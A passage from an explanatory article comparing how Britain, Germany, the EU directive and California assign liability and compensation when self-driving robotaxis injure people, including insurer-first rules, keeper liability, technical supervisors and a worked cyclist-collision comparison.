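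The Act sets no cap on compensation for injuries, though it limits payments for damaged property. If the victim was partly to blame, the court reduces the award as it would in any other road accident. The insurer can't use its policy terms to avoid paying a third party. For instance, if the car's owner ignored a safety-critical software update, the insurer must still pay an injured cyclist, but can then try to recover the money from the owner.

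The first step helps victims, but insurers can still dispute causation. If a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag and a cyclist behind it swerves and falls, the insurer might argue that the cyclist was following too closely and that the car did not cause the fall. The law firm Burness Paull (2018) reported that Britain's two law reform commissions wanted more clarity on causation, shared fault and how long companies keep data.

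Some of the British rules are still unsettled. In its call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the government expected courts to decide shared fault case by case. It was also considering whether to make companies share data with insurers, who need to know whether the automated driving system (ADS) was on. The commissions had recommended keeping the data for 39 months, which covers the three years a victim has to sue plus three months to retrieve the records. Victims of uninsured self-driving cars also have no settled route to compensation yet.

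The insurer's second step, recovering from a software developer, is harder because it normally has to prove negligence or a defect under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened on October 8, 2026, acknowledges that claimants may face "significant evidential hurdles" in complex technical cases. The commission proposes to count software as a product however the customer receives it, and to let courts presume a defect in some cases. It expects to make final recommendations in late 2027.

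Until Parliament changes the 1987 law, a developer can defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. An update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault long after many of the cars had entered service. If a similar fault occurred in Britain, the insurer could have to bear the cost of claims, which it would pass on to fleets through higher premiums.

### The company that answers for the driving

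The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with regulation and criminal law. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorize it, and a company must become its "authorised self-driving entity". This company, usually the carmaker or software developer, has general responsibility for ensuring that the car keeps driving safely and legally. It must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations.

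A second company, the licensed operator, oversees journeys with no "user in charge", meaning that nobody on board could take the controls. The operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. Waymo could hold both roles. If two companies split them, the first would be responsible for a car that misread a fire scene, and the operator would be responsible for a remote team that left the car there for 20 minutes.

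The British Act requires the government to write safety principles designed to make authorized cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than the human average, but the Act leaves the details to the principles, so it's not yet clear how a company would prove it had met them. Industry representatives in Virginia called a similar benchmark subjective.

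The standard applies to permission to drive, while the 2018 Act governs compensation. A child hit near a school could therefore recover from the insurer even if the fleet was much safer than careful drivers. Geistfeld's proposal, by contrast, would let a company use its fleet's good record to defeat a design claim.

The immunity for users in charge matters more for private cars than for robotaxis. Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person who could take control but is letting the car drive does not commit an offense because of how it drives. The protection ends if the car prompts them to take over and they don't do so in time. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or parking offenses if they choose to leave the car where it stopped. They must also remain fit to drive, so they can't be drunk.

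When a car with nobody in charge breaks a traffic law, the British government can require the authorized company to take specific steps by a deadline. California's notices of noncompliance start a similar process, but the British government can also impose a financial penalty, and the Act allows it to link the maximum to the company's turnover. A maximum linked to turnover would avoid the problem with San Francisco's parking fines, which cost Waymo a few cents a ride.

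Britain will also be able to order a company to compensate road users for "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance". An ambulance crew stuck behind a robotaxi might receive this compensation if the car had committed an offense, for instance by failing to obey a police officer's signal.

A company or individual that gives the government false safety information, or withholds required information, commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A senior manager who consents to the original offense is also guilty of it. By comparison, Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 over its false crash report.

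### What Britain allows in December 2026

Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. The part that governs permits for automated passenger services took effect on May 15, 2026, but the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for the rest. Companies can't yet become authorized self-driving entities, and users in charge don't yet have immunity.

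The British government has created a temporary route for driverless pilot schemes. A company needs an exemption from some vehicle rules and, if it carries passengers, a permit. Its cars must also be on the official list of self-driving vehicles. The company must present a safety case and show that the automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. Remote staff may send guidance to the car but may not control it. The company must report certain incidents, such as collisions, within 24 hours.

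Pilot operators also need insurance that covers liability under the 2018 Act. The insurer-first rule has been in force since 2021, but it applies only to cars on the official list, so these pilots could be its first real test with robotaxis. The pilots are likely to use conventional cars, because the department doesn't expect to approve vehicles without a driver's seat or manual controls under its current rules. That would exclude the Zoox vehicle and Tesla's Cybercab.

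Uber and the British developer Wayve started carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, 2026, with a licensed driver in every car (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The driver must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the car throughout the trip. At the time, no company had completed even the first stage of London's driverless permit process. Wayve's cars still had drivers on November 1, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

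Waymo announced in October 2025 that it planned to offer driverless rides in London in 2026, but that now looks unachievable. *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) attributes the delay to infighting at Transport for London, technical problems and a power struggle at City Hall.

Under the present UK arrangement, a cyclist hit by a driverless pilot car could have an easier claim than one hit by a car with a safety driver. The government does not treat cars in trials with a safety driver as self-driving, so the insurer-first rule doesn't apply. If the software suddenly steered the car into a cyclist and the driver had half a second to react, a court might find that the driver was not careless. The cyclist would then have to make a case against the company behind the software.

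Nicholas Bevan, a critic of the 2018 Act, argued in *Automated Vehicles and Liability for Vehicle Defects* (2019) for a wider review of how the law protects accident victims. The London trials support his case, because a cyclist cannot control which kind of permit the company chose.

### Germany's keeper liability

Germany avoids that problem because its rule covers human-driven cars too. Under its Road Traffic Act, the "keeper" of a vehicle is liable if its operation injures someone. The keeper is whoever runs the vehicle for their own benefit and controls its use. For a robotaxi, that would normally be the fleet company. The victim does not have to prove carelessness, a defect or that the ADS was on.

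The keeper's main defense is force majeure, an outside event so unusual that even extreme care could not have prevented the harm. A software error comes from inside the car, so it wouldn't qualify. The keeper can still reduce the payment by showing that the victim was partly at fault.

Insurance is compulsory, and a victim can claim directly from the insurer. The keeper can't use its terms of service to escape liability for injuries to paying passengers. A waiver like the one Uber reportedly used in Pittsburgh would not defeat a claim under this rule.

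Keeper liability is a long-established rule in Germany. According to *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* (Hausding, 2026), the German parliament was due to vote in July 2026 on extending it to electric scooters, so that people injured by scooters could claim damages more easily.

The law caps the keeper's liability. For a car driving itself, the limit is €10 million for all the deaths and injuries in one accident, twice the usual amount. This is enough for almost any accident with one victim. But suppose a robotaxi hits a crowd and injures 30 people, each with losses of €500,000. Their claims come to €15 million, so each person would receive two thirds:

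€500,000 × 10 / 15 = €333,333

To recover the rest, they would have to prove negligence or a product defect, neither of which is subject to this cap. The $129 million in losses that the Benavides jury found is more than ten times the limit, although German courts award far less than American juries for pain and suffering.

### The technical supervisor

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved areas. Each car must have a technical supervisor, a person who can work remotely and does not have to watch the road constantly. If the car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it can propose a maneuver for the supervisor to allow or refuse. The supervisor must also respond to fault reports, switch off the ADS when necessary, and contact the passengers if the car stops in a minimal risk condition.

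The keeper must make sure that somebody performs these duties and must insure that person against liability. German law defines the person's duties more clearly than California law does. After a mistake like the Austin agent's wrong answer about a school bus, a German investigator could judge it against a list of statutory duties. An injured child could claim from the keeper without waiting for the investigation's result.

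Naming a supervisor could make an employee the obvious person to blame for a decision that the company gave them only seconds to make. The statute also doesn't specify how many cars one person may supervise. During a power cut like San Francisco's, a fleet could have a qualified supervisor assigned to every car and still leave most of the cars waiting for help.

Another criticism is that keeper liability makes the fleet company pay even when another company wrote the faulty software. This is reasonable from the victim's point of view, since the fleet company is easy to identify and has insurance. But if the fleet company's insurer can't recover the cost from the developer, the developer has less reason to prevent crashes.

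These rules may soon matter to Waymo. In August 2026 the company announced plans for a German service, starting with mapping and tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and counts software as a product, which had long been disputed. It also covers a company that makes a product for its own use, so a robotaxi company could not avoid liability by arguing that it sells rides rather than cars.

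Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person still has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier.

First, once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. American courts already allow broad discovery, but many European courts have traditionally given claimants much less access to a defendant's files.

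The directive also requires courts to presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm.

A robotaxi that drove through a red light into a crosswalk might satisfy the third condition. For a less obvious fault, a court can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

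Manufacturers also remain responsible for updates. A company normally has a defense if the defect did not exist when the product went on the market, but not if the defect came from software under its control. Waymo's school-bus update would fall under that exception.

The directive's standard, "the safety that people are entitled to expect", resembles California's consumer-expectation test and has the same weakness in disputes over software. A presumption helps a claimant who lacks evidence, but it doesn't establish how well the software should have driven. Companies may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states can restrict this defense.

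Small software companies complain about facing the same strict liability as large manufacturers. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) expects the new liability rules to matter more than the EU's AI Act to small Austrian businesses that build their own software.

### When the directive applies

The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. As of early December, they therefore apply to no robotaxi. Cars already in use stay under the old law, though a later update that substantially changes a car may bring it under the new one. Courts will have to decide which updates are substantial, and that dispute could arise soon for a fleet that receives new driving software every few weeks.

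Member states must also write the directive into their own law. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the governing coalition announced in a press release that the bill had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). According to Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), the German rules will cover apps, software and AI from December 9.

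Austria will almost certainly be late in implementing the directive. It consulted on a draft until November 12, but Januschewsky found that by December 4 the government had still not put a bill before parliament. An individual generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so someone injured in Vienna by a car that entered service on December 10 would have to rely on existing Austrian law. Judges would interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allowed.

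### One collision under four systems

Suppose a robotaxi turns across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist. A software update two weeks earlier had made the car underestimate the speed of bicycles. One company runs the fleet and another wrote the software. The cyclist's losses come to one million in the local currency, and a court finds her 20% at fault because she had no lights. All four systems would normally reduce her award to 800,000, but they differ in how she would get it.

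| | Who pays first | What she must prove | Who probably bears the final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (driverless pilot) | The car's insurer | The car was driving itself and helped cause the crash | The insurer, unless it can prove a case against the developer |
| Germany | The fleet company's insurer | The car's operation injured her | The developer, if the insurer can prove a defect |
| EU directive alone | The manufacturer, if it settles or loses | A defect caused her injury, with help from disclosure and presumptions | The manufacturer, perhaps shared with a supplier |
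| California | Whichever company settles or loses | Negligence, or a design that caused her injury | Whoever the court or the companies' contracts make responsible |

A crash victim is best off in Germany or in a British pilot. In California, even under the risk-benefit test, she might need an expert to show that the design caused the crash. Under the EU's product liability directive alone, she would also need to show a defect. The directive is rarely a victim's only option, though, because every EU country has its own rules for traffic accidents and requires motor insurance.

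The German insurer has a better chance than the British one of passing on the cost. If the car entered service after December 9, the insurer can take over the cyclist's rights under the new product law, including its disclosure rules and presumptions. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that an update introduced the fault, although a British developer still could, at least until Parliament acts on the Law Commission's proposals.

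If Waymo both ran the fleet and wrote the software, this second step would largely disappear, because an insurer is unlikely to sue its own customer. Waymo would eventually pay for crashes through its premiums, which would give it the same incentive to prevent them that Abraham and Rabin wanted their fund to create.

None of the four systems does much for the patient in the delayed ambulance. His family would not have to prove carelessness in Britain or Germany, but they would still have to show that the robotaxi probably caused his death. Britain's power to order compensation for "inconvenience", which is not yet in force, might at least make the company pay something for blocking the road.

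An injured cyclist in Britain or Germany can be paid quickly without finding out why the software misjudged her speed, so her claim might not reveal the fault. Britain's 2024 Act partly addresses this problem by requiring the government to investigate the causes of incidents that might justify enforcement action, and to publish an annual report on how authorized cars perform. Until those duties take effect, the public will depend on what pilot operators report to the government and what the government chooses to release.
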